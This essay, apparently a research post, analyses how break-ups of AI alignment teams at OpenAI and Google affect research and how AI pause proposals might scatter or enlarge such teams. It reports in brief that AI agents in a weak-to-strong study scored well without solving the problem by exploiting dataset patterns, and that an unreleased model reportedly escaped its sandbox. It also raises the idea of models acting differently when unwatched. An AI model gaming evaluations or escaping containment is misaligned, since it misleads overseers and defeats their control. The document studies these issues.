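Google has moved safety staff both into and out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. In April 2024 it transferred its Responsible AI teams there from Google Research to bring them closer to where the company builds its models, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks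 in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they also feared losing access. Employees raised these concerns before the effects of the move could be seen.

| Date | Team | What happened | Where members went |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google's Responsible AI teams | Moved from Google Research to DeepMind | Stayed with their teams |
| May 2024 | Superalignment, OpenAI | Disbanded | Other OpenAI teams or other employers |
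| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Disbanded | Other OpenAI teams; leader left |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Disbanded | Other OpenAI teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams | Merged with research under one leader | Mostly unclear; head of safety systems left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, OpenAI | Reportedly disbanded; OpenAI disputes this | Existing OpenAI teams |
| September 2026 | Google's AI responsibility team | Moved from DeepMind to global affairs | Planned to move as a group |

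Google's 2026 transfer and the end of Mission Alignment carried different risks. A team that moves as a group can keep all its working relationships but lose its access to models. Mission Alignment's seven members stayed with their employer and so kept any firm-specific capital, but if each joined a different team, all 21 pairs of colleagues stopped working side by side. They could still message each other easily, so the break was less complete than one between rival companies.

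### Where the Superalignment researchers went

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023 with twelve authors. It addressed the problem that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that directly yet, so the researchers used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model often did better than the weak one, which suggests that imperfect supervision can bring out abilities that the supervisor lacks.

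The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR* = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. With a weak teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

Publications and news reports give a partial account of what the twelve authors did next.

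| Authors | Public record after the paper |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI in May 2024; now leads a team at Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Left by August 2024; at Anthropic by June 2025 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left by August 2024; published with Leike at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Jeff Wu | Left by August 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned in May 2024; co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence |
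| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Left before OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar | Still publishing safety research at OpenAI after the break-up |
| Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet | Not among the departures that Goldman names |

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned after Aschenbrenner's departure, so the team had begun to lose people before it formally ended.

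Leike, Burns and Kirchner all went to Anthropic, but they do not seem to have moved as a group. Leike left in May, Goldman lists Burns and Kirchner among those who had left by August, and Kokotajlo told her that the departures were not coordinated. In the joint moves of star analysts, by contrast, a bank hired colleagues together.

Twelve authors make 66 pairs. The three at Anthropic account for three of them, and the five who may have stayed at OpenAI account for up to ten. By this count, at most about a fifth of the pairs shared an employer afterwards, though the share is higher if other departing authors also ended up together. Counting separated pairs probably overstates the damage, because two people can appear on a twelve-author paper without having worked closely. The count also leaves out colleagues who were not authors.

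### Which lines of work continued

At least two of the team's research interests continued at Anthropic. In June 2025 Burns and Leike, with thirteen co-authors, published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), which addresses a closely related problem, how to train a model when people cannot supply reliable labels. In their method, the model labels its own training examples. An algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. For instance, it might reject a set in which two different answers to the same sum are both labelled correct.

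The method matched training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. It was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. It did no better than chance when the researchers arbitrarily defined the best poems as those that mentioned the sun, because a model has no reason to connect the sun with good poetry.

This line of work is older than the Superalignment team. Before joining OpenAI, Burns had written a paper with other colleagues on finding what a model knows without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues present their method as a realistic successor to that work. Burns and Leike did work together again, but none of the other thirteen authors had worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The continuation is therefore better evidence that a researcher can take ideas and skills between employers than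 that a partnership survived.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), which Kirchner and Leike wrote with Wen, Qiu and one other person, has a more direct link to the 2023 paper. They gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code with one another. Two of the five researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

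The researchers could do this without anything that belonged to OpenAI. They used small models and datasets that anyone can download, took the published 2023 method as a baseline, and released their own code. OpenAI had also released code with the original paper, so much of what the project needed had been available outside the company for years.

When the researchers adapted one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic uses commercially, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew. The agents made fast progress on one well-defined version of the problem, but this does not yet show that they can replace a team that knows a particular company's models.

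One of Superalignment's founding aims was to automate alignment research, and that work has continued since the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, stopped working together. An August 2026 report from Anthropic cites the two for the idea and describes AI agents that looked for ways to train out common failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' methods improved models' scores on safety tests without making the models less capable, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

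Researchers with no apparent connection to the team have also taken up its work. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a step in which the strong model decides whether it needs the weak model's label, and cites versions of the idea for image recognition and for debate between models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the same literature. Once OpenAI had published the method, work on it could continue without the twelve authors staying together.

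The work that stopped is harder to identify. OpenAI ended the dedicated team less than a year into a planned four-year effort. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped an unpublished experiment, so a project with no later paper may have ended, continued in secret or become part of something else. A later paper does not prove that work continued either. In June 2024, a month after the break-up, OpenAI published a study that Leike co-wrote on models trained to find errors in other models' code. He had already left, so most of the work must have come before the team ended.

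### How small the field is

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment. They were spread over several dozen organisations, many with fewer than ten researchers. He counted about 500 more in governance and other non-technical work. The field has probably grown since, but it is still far smaller than the life sciences.

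The roughly 14 departures Kokotajlo counted were nearly half of the people doing safety work at OpenAI, one of a handful of companies where a researcher can study the most capable models before release. In a field of 600, they would be little more than 2%. A break-up can therefore greatly affect one company's safety work while barely changing the number of researchers in the field.

The field is also concentrated around particular people. Leike is an author of the 2023 paper and of both Anthropic papers that continue its themes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, he and his colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers holds back progress, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, the field loses more when five people spend a few months getting used to new colleagues than a crowded field would, where someone else would probably be working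 on the same question. The agents' results suggest that this shortage may ease, at least for problems where a computer can score the answer.

### What an alignment team may hold jointly

The table lists what an alignment team may hold and what happens to each part when its members leave for different employers.

| What the team holds | Main form | What happens when members leave for different employers |
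|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | Employer's property | Stay behind unless the employer has published them |
| Written records of failed experiments | Employer's property | Stay behind, though members remember some of the results |
| Skill with internal models and tools | Firm-specific capital | Loses most of its use |
| Judgement about which experiments to trust | General human capital, often tacit | Goes with each person |
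| Knowing who has tried what and whom to ask | Transactive memory | Loses most of its use |
| Knowing how far to rely on a colleague's work | Team-specific capital | Useful again only if the two reunite |

Researchers publish what worked more often than what failed, so a team's members may be the only people who know about its failures. Wen, Ankner and colleagues mention that their search often got stuck if they began by giving every example a random label, and that starting with about eight labelled examples worked better. The attempt to adapt the agents' method to Claude Sonnet 4 is a larger example. Both results are public, but most teams must have many that are not. A former member may remember that a method failed but be unable to say so, because employers commonly require departing staff to keep unpublished work confidential. That person's new team could then spend a month trying a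 method that one of its members already suspects will fail.

Judgement about experiments is general human capital, which a researcher can take to any laboratory even if she learned it from a particular group. For example, the AI agents in the weak-to-strong project sometimes found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the correct one. On the coding test, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. A researcher who has seen this will be suspicious of a high score on such datasets.

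Checking results may depend on colleagues. Wen, Ankner and colleagues at first thought their results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on different datasets, made a copy of the data with the labels removed, and had one coauthor reproduce the findings separately with different code. Anyone can learn to do these checks, but it takes longer to learn which colleague will do them carefully and say so if the results don't hold up.

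Someone who has spent two years with one company's models may know which training runs had faults and which measurements are unreliable. Reassigning people within OpenAI should have wasted less of this knowledge than losing them to Anthropic did, provided they could still use the models. But a rival developer can also give a newcomer good models to study.

Some groups may never have built much shared memory. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's account of a whole company, so it is weak evidence of how a small research team shares knowledge. But it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a group on an organisation chart has much team-specific capital to lose.

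A team that knows it is about to close could preserve some of its knowledge by writing down its failed experiments and who worked on each. The employer would own that record, and former members might not be able to consult it, so it would help them most if the employer agreed to publish it.

### Measuring the effect of a break-up

The accounts of these reorganisations give headcounts, job titles and what people said, but none measures the researchers' output before and after. The papers from Anthropic show that some work continued, but not whether it went faster or slower than it would have at OpenAI. A simple count of papers before and after May 2024 would not show this either.

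Researchers' output could rise after their team breaks up, even though they have lost valuable partners, if they had been short of computing power and a new employer gave them more. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem its Superalignment team was working on. According to Fortune (2024), it never fulfilled that commitment.

Publication rules also affect how much researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". If he was right, someone who moved to a more permissive employer would publish more without doing more research. A sound study would need a measure that depends less on each company's rules, such as having experts rate all the work, published and unpublished, without knowing who did it.

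The study would also need a comparison group of similar researchers whose teams stayed together over the same years. This is especially important in AI, where agents now do some of the research and everyone's output may be rising. The study would have to include team members who left research, because following only those who still publish would hide what may be the largest loss. It would also compare people who lost most of their close collaborators with people from the same team who kept theirs, to separate the effect of lost partnerships from other changes, much as Baghai and colleagues did with inventors after bankruptcies.

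The biggest obstacle to measuring the loss is sample size. Suppose that alignment researchers average three papers a year, and that the change in one person's yearly output between periods has a standard deviation of two papers. The table shows the smallest average loss that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level, with a comparison group the same size as the affected group.

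| Researchers affected | Smallest detectable loss, papers a year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 30 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 26% |
| 700 | 0.3 | 10% |

A study of a team the size of Mission Alignment could detect a loss only if the team's members stopped publishing altogether. Even if everyone in Kokotajlo's count of 30 had dispersed, the average loss would have to be nearly half of their output to be detectable. An unlimited comparison group would lower these thresholds by about 30%, but they would still be far above the 9% loss that Jaravel and colleagues found after a co-inventor's death. Detecting a loss of about that size would take more affected researchers than McAleese counted in the whole field. The real requirement is higher still, because the calculation treats researchers as independent, although teammates share projects and setbacks.

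Researchers could learn more by combining data on break-ups at many companies and nonprofits, or by running an experiment. Weak-to-strong supervision would suit an experiment because a computer can score the result. Established pairs and newly formed pairs could each spend a week on the same version of the problem, with equal computing power, and the organisers could compare their PGR scores. This would be a version of the radio experiment with skilled people and a harder task. It would not measure any advantage long-standing partners have in choosing a problem, and AI agents already do very well at this problem. The organisers might therefore learn more by asking each pair to propose a research plan and having experts judge the plans without knowing who wrote them.

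## Would a pause break up alignment teams, and what would it cost

No pause so far has been long or strict enough to show what would happen to alignment teams, so any forecast depends on the terms of the proposal. Some proposals would stop only the largest training runs, while others would ban much AI research, possibly including some alignment experiments.

### What the proposals would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), is one of the strictest plans for a pause. Under the proposed treaty, which could last for decades, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many.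 Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach that level in about a week. Companies could still offer their existing models.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a limit on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because developers keep finding better data and methods. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable. This includes research on post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of data.

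Much alignment research concerns that same stage. The treaty's article on research exempts work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, but does not mention alignment. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A team with a new way of training models not to deceive people might therefore be unable to test it beyond a small scale. Weak-to-strong training would be especially hard to classify, because its purpose is to bring out abilities that a model's supervisor lacks.

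A pause might restrict small experiments too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. A government that wanted to stop capability research would have to police experiments of this size, where it is often hard to tell capability work from alignment work. Both papers distinguish banned research from "controlled" research, which scientists could continue under monitoring. What happened to alignment teams would depend heavily on how their work was classified.

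Other proposals would leave alignment research alone or expand it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, argued in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He would put the effort into security and alignment instead, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

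*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The company would move staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and would define the pause around its existing teams to limit disruption.

OpenAI has already tried something similar. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

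Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. He has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two countries also commit to doing the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it.

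| Proposal | What would stop | Effect on alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable | Small experiments could probably continue; new training methods might need an exemption |
| Irving's company pause | One company's frontier training, perhaps also its smaller capability experiments | Gains staff |
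| Christiano's pause | Progress on algorithms | Gains effort |
| OpenAI's 2026 pause | Frontier training at one company | Safety work gained resources |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Capability research in two countries | Both countries must do it |
| Amodei's wait between models | Use of a new model to build the next, for 60 to 90 days | Continues |

### How a halt could lead to a break-up

The most obvious way a pause could break up alignment teams is by reducing their funding. A company that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, but investors have paid for the prospect of better ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. If investors lost confidence, companies would cut staff. Capability researchers would run out of work first, but alignment teams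 would also have fewer new models to prepare for release. Nonprofits could lose funding too if their donors hold AI shares.

A pause could leave alignment teams with more computing power or less. A ban on large training runs would free chips, which a company could give to its alignment teams or rent to customers. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power but did not deliver it, so alignment does not automatically get a share. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI requires targeting the chips. If governments removed chips instead of restricting their use, alignment researchers would lose computing power along with everyone else.

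Researchers who kept their jobs would usually keep their access to existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on Scher and colleagues' treaty, in which people could use today's models freely. But if someone had already built catastrophically dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor their use and might treat AI research as a prohibited use. That could stop an alignment team from using AI agents to run its experiments.

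Motivation is harder to predict. People who joined the field because they thought time was short might feel less need to stay. Others might object to the inspections, which could include interviews, checks on where they work and monitoring software on their computers. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it does not refer to alignment, but alignment researchers who could not tell whether their work was legal might also leave.

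A team can also break up because its members resign in protest. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the view that companies should stop unilaterally and that employees worried about AI risk should quit. If an alignment team resigned and scattered, its shared knowledge would be lost even if the company never paused.

### How a pause could keep teams together or enlarge them

A company that stops training more capable models has skilled people with less to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If 2% of them moved into alignment, the field would gain about 100 people. They would need time to learn the work, but some would already know the company's models and tools, so established alignment teams could grow without hiring from outside the company.

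A treaty could also create demand for alignment research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only once the alignment field was strong and had years of success. Governments that wanted the halt to end would then have a reason to pay for alignment teams. The draft's lack of an exemption is more surprising given this, since the treaty could obstruct the research needed to lift its restrictions.

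*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that, under a 36-month pause, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 2.3% to 1.6% if the country that is behind did as much safety research as the leader. The model assumes that doing as much research would give that country the leader's level of safety knowledge from the start. Newly assembled teams probably could not do that, because they seem to need two to five years to match established ones. The benefit would therefore arrive later than the model implies, particularly in a short pause.

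A voluntary pause at a profitable company seems unlikely to break up its alignment teams, and OpenAI's decision to shift resources towards safety is consistent with this. The risk is greater under a long treaty with falling investment and unclear rules about which research is legal. Even then, a team would lose much of its joint knowledge only if it lost its funding and its members couldn't find work together elsewhere.

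### What supporters and critics argue

Supporters of slowing down mostly argue that safety research needs time. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that humanity will be destroyed if developers lack the time at each stage to make the next one safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, made a similar case in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies push ahead as fast as they can.

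Some alignment researchers are themselves asking for a slower pace. Axios quoted Leo Gao, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper who stayed at OpenAI, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He was one of 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support developing tools for slowing automated AI research but does not call for a pause.

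In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei agrees that capabilities are advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race as well.

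Enforcement is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

None of these arguments concerns what alignment teams know jointly, though Alexander's comes closest. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead, then spend the last months of their lead studying the most advanced models with the best alignment teams they can assemble. His case rests on where the teams are and which models they can study. It would be a stronger argument against breaking up teams if he added that a good team takes years to build. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that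 in practice such a plan means accelerating now in the hope of using the extra time well later.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes an argument of the same form about money. AI progress depends on investment, investors are easily frightened, and once momentum is lost it will be hard to recover, so a pause probably means an "AI winter". Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development failing to restart for a very long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. That is a good answer about the technology as a whole. It is less reassuring about a particular team, whose members may be settled in other jobs by the time anyone wants them back.

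### An estimate for 200 researchers

A rough calculation, with assumed values for every input, shows how large the loss from dispersal would have to be to outweigh the time a pause gains. Suppose alignment researchers would have three years to work before somebody built superintelligence, and a pause would add two more. The unit of output is the researcher-year, the amount one person would produce in a year with no disruption.

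| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers affected | 200 | Illustrative |
| Share dispersed by the pause | 40% | Illustrative |
| Share of those who leave the field | 12% | The extra share of team inventors who had stopped patenting two years after a bankruptcy |
| Output lost by the rest | 10% | Slightly more than the average loss after a co-inventor's death |
| Duration of the loss | 5 years | The whole period, with no recovery |
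| Extra working time | 2 years | Illustrative |

The pause disperses 80 people, of whom 9.6 leave and 70.4 stay. The yearly loss is:

*9.6 + (0.10 × 70.4) = 16.6 researcher-years*

Over five years, the loss from dispersal comes to about 83 researcher-years. The two extra years add 2 × 200, or 400 researcher-years, so the field gains about 317 after losing about a fifth of the benefit to dispersal.

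Some of these break-ups would have happened without a pause, as OpenAI's reorganisations did, so the 40% should include only those a pause would cause. Assuming no recovery may also be pessimistic. Inventors whose employers went bankrupt and scientists who lost coauthors in Nazi Germany seem to have largely recovered within about five years. But the losses after collaborators' deaths did not fade, and 10% may be too low for someone who loses several close partners at once.

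Changing the assumptions shows what it would take to cancel the gain completely.

| Dispersed | Leave the field | Output lost by the rest | Researcher-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 10% | 83 |
| 100% | 12% | 10% | 208 |
| 100% | 12% | 32% | About 400 |
| 100% | 33% | 10% | About 400 |

Even if a pause dispersed all 200 researchers, those who stayed in the field would have to lose about 32% of their output for five years to cancel the gain. That is more than three times the average loss after a co-inventor's death. In the earlier example, two researchers with an eight-year partnership lost 25% of their output when they lost everything the partnership had added.

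The last row of the table is easier to imagine. A third of the inventors whose employers went bankrupt had stopped patenting within two years, although many of them would have stopped anyway. Of the 83 researcher-years lost in the main estimate, 48 come from people who leave and 35 from the lower output of those who stay, so keeping people in the field matters more than keeping every partnership intact.

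Newcomers could offset the entire loss. If 100 capability researchers moved into alignment and were half as productive as established researchers, they would add 250 researcher-years over the five years, three times the main estimate of the loss.

With a short pause, a much smaller loss from dispersal would cancel out the research time gained. A 90-day pause would give 200 researchers about 49 extra researcher-years. If it dispersed 40% of them, the loss over the following three and a quarter years would be about 54 researcher-years. A company is unlikely to close its alignment teams because of a three-month delay, but if it used the delay to reorganise them, the field could end up worse off.

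### What an average hides

The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it cannot show the loss of an irreplaceable group. Suppose that five of the 200 form the only team that knows how to test whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being watched. If the team disperses, the calculated loss would be about five researcher-years, or roughly 1% of the gain from the pause. But if nobody else takes up the question, all work on it stops. More output on other questions would not make up for this if developers needed the answer before they could safely release a more capable model.

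A new team could restart the work, but if it took two years to become as good as the old one, it would use up all the time added by a two-year pause. A ten-year pause would leave plenty of time to rebuild. Dispersal is therefore most dangerous when a pause lasts long enough to break up teams but ends before new ones mature.

Work done in the two extra years may also be less valuable than usual. If legal restrictions or a lack of computing power made it only about 14% as valuable, the gain would disappear even if only 40% of researchers dispersed. Even a well-funded team that stayed together and kept its shared knowledge would produce very little if all its experiments were waiting for approval.

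People disagree about how much alignment researchers could learn from existing models. Alexander thinks the best time to study alignment is just before superintelligence, with the most advanced models available. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would let companies advance when they can show it is safe, partly because this gives researchers more time with capable AI systems. If these views are right, a year of work on today's models is worth less than a year on later ones. An early pause could still be useful, but counting researcher-years would overstate its value.

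### AI systems as a team's memory

A team that disperses today may lose less than evidence on inventors and scientists from past decades suggests, because AI systems now take part in much research and leave records of it. Someone who joins a project like Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment with AI agents can look up failed attempts that a human team might never have written down.

An agent with access to these records could also replace part of a group's transactive memory. A newcomer with a question about a faulty dataset could ask the agent instead of having to know which colleague to ask. Because an agent's memory can be copied, five colleagues who left for five employers could each take the complete record of what they had tried together, whereas only one employer can hire any particular person.

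Ownership would probably prevent this, because the logs would stay behind with the team's code and data. A treaty could make access even harder. Scher lists measures to prevent the spread of AI systems that can do AI research, and those systems would hold the most useful memory of a team's work.

The best-known experiment on AI and teamwork is *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products. Some worked alone and others in pairs that combined a technical and a commercial specialist, and half of each group could use a chatbot. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical and commercial specialists each tended to propose ideas from their own field, but AI closed much of this gap.

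These results suggest that AI can supply expertise a missing partner would have provided, which would help a biologist who had lost her statistician. They provide little evidence about team-specific capital. Dell'Acqua and colleagues formed the pairs at random for a short task, so the pairs had no long shared history to lose. The chatbot had not taken part in the participants' earlier work, and nobody tested whether it could help someone whose long-standing partner had left.

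Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied people who did have years of accumulated knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they gave 16 programmers 246 tasks in software projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. One likely reason was that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects.

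The slowdown is out of date, since current models can often finish tasks that would take a programmer a day or more. But a better model still cannot look up something that nobody recorded. Even a full record of what a team did is not always enough to repeat its success in a new setting. The AI agents at Anthropic had a full record of their methods, yet the researchers could not get one of the best to work well on a larger commercial model.

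Agents that work beside a team for months may pick up some of its unwritten knowledge. They could notice that one member's time estimates are always too low, or that another finds errors everyone else misses. This would help a replacement who joined the remaining members, but would be of little use once everyone had left. None of these studies broke up an established team and gave some of its members the old logs and agents. Such an experiment would show how much of the joint term AI can preserve.

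If AI agents come to do most alignment research, relationships between human researchers will account for a smaller share of the field's output. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A pause that kept the agents running could then preserve most of a team's capacity even if some members left. Switching the agents off could destroy much of that capacity even if nobody was dismissed. But Scher and colleagues doubt that early advanced systems would be trustworthy or capable enough to solve alignment.

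### Safeguards for alignment teams

Governments could give alignment research a clear exemption by placing it in the controlled category and approving new training methods quickly. This would protect the value of the extra years more than any other safeguard, and it would reassure researchers that their work was legal. But capability researchers would have an incentive to describe their work as alignment, so somebody would have to review the experiments.

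A funder could offer a threatened team a single grant on condition that most of its members stay together. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for keeping people employed. It was founded in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Assuming each researcher costs $500,000 a year, supporting all 80 dispersed researchers for two years would cost $80 million. Funding every existing team would also preserve weak ones and outdated methods. A funder could reduce this risk by offering two years of support and then reviewing the work.

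If a company must close a team, it could let another employer hire the members together. This is one of the better-supported safeguards, because star analysts who moved with colleagues showed no significant fall in performance. Those analysts may have been unusual, however. A joint move costs little, but it requires an employer with room for a group. Companies would also have to waive any non-compete clauses and any clauses that forbid former employees to recruit their colleagues.

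**Waiving non-competes.** After a company went bankrupt, its inventors were less likely to stay with most of their old team if their state strictly enforced non-competes, though it is unclear whether this reduced their output. A waiver would make little difference in California, where several leading AI companies are based, because courts there do not enforce non-competes, but it could matter more elsewhere.

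**Continued access to models.** A company could let former staff keep studying its models, so that they kept their firm-specific skills even after losing their colleagues. This conflicts with Christiano's demand that companies protect their models and research secrets from theft. Researchers who only need to question a model could do so remotely, but those who study its internal workings need much deeper access and might have to work in a secure facility. Access would help only while the company kept the older models running.

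**Records of failed experiments.** AI agents could help a closing team record its failed experiments faster by drafting a list for members to correct. Scher's proposed inspections already include record-keeping and disclosure on request, so a treaty might require companies to keep much of this material anyway. Publishing the list would help former members most, but it might first need a review to check that it doesn't reveal ways to make AI more capable.
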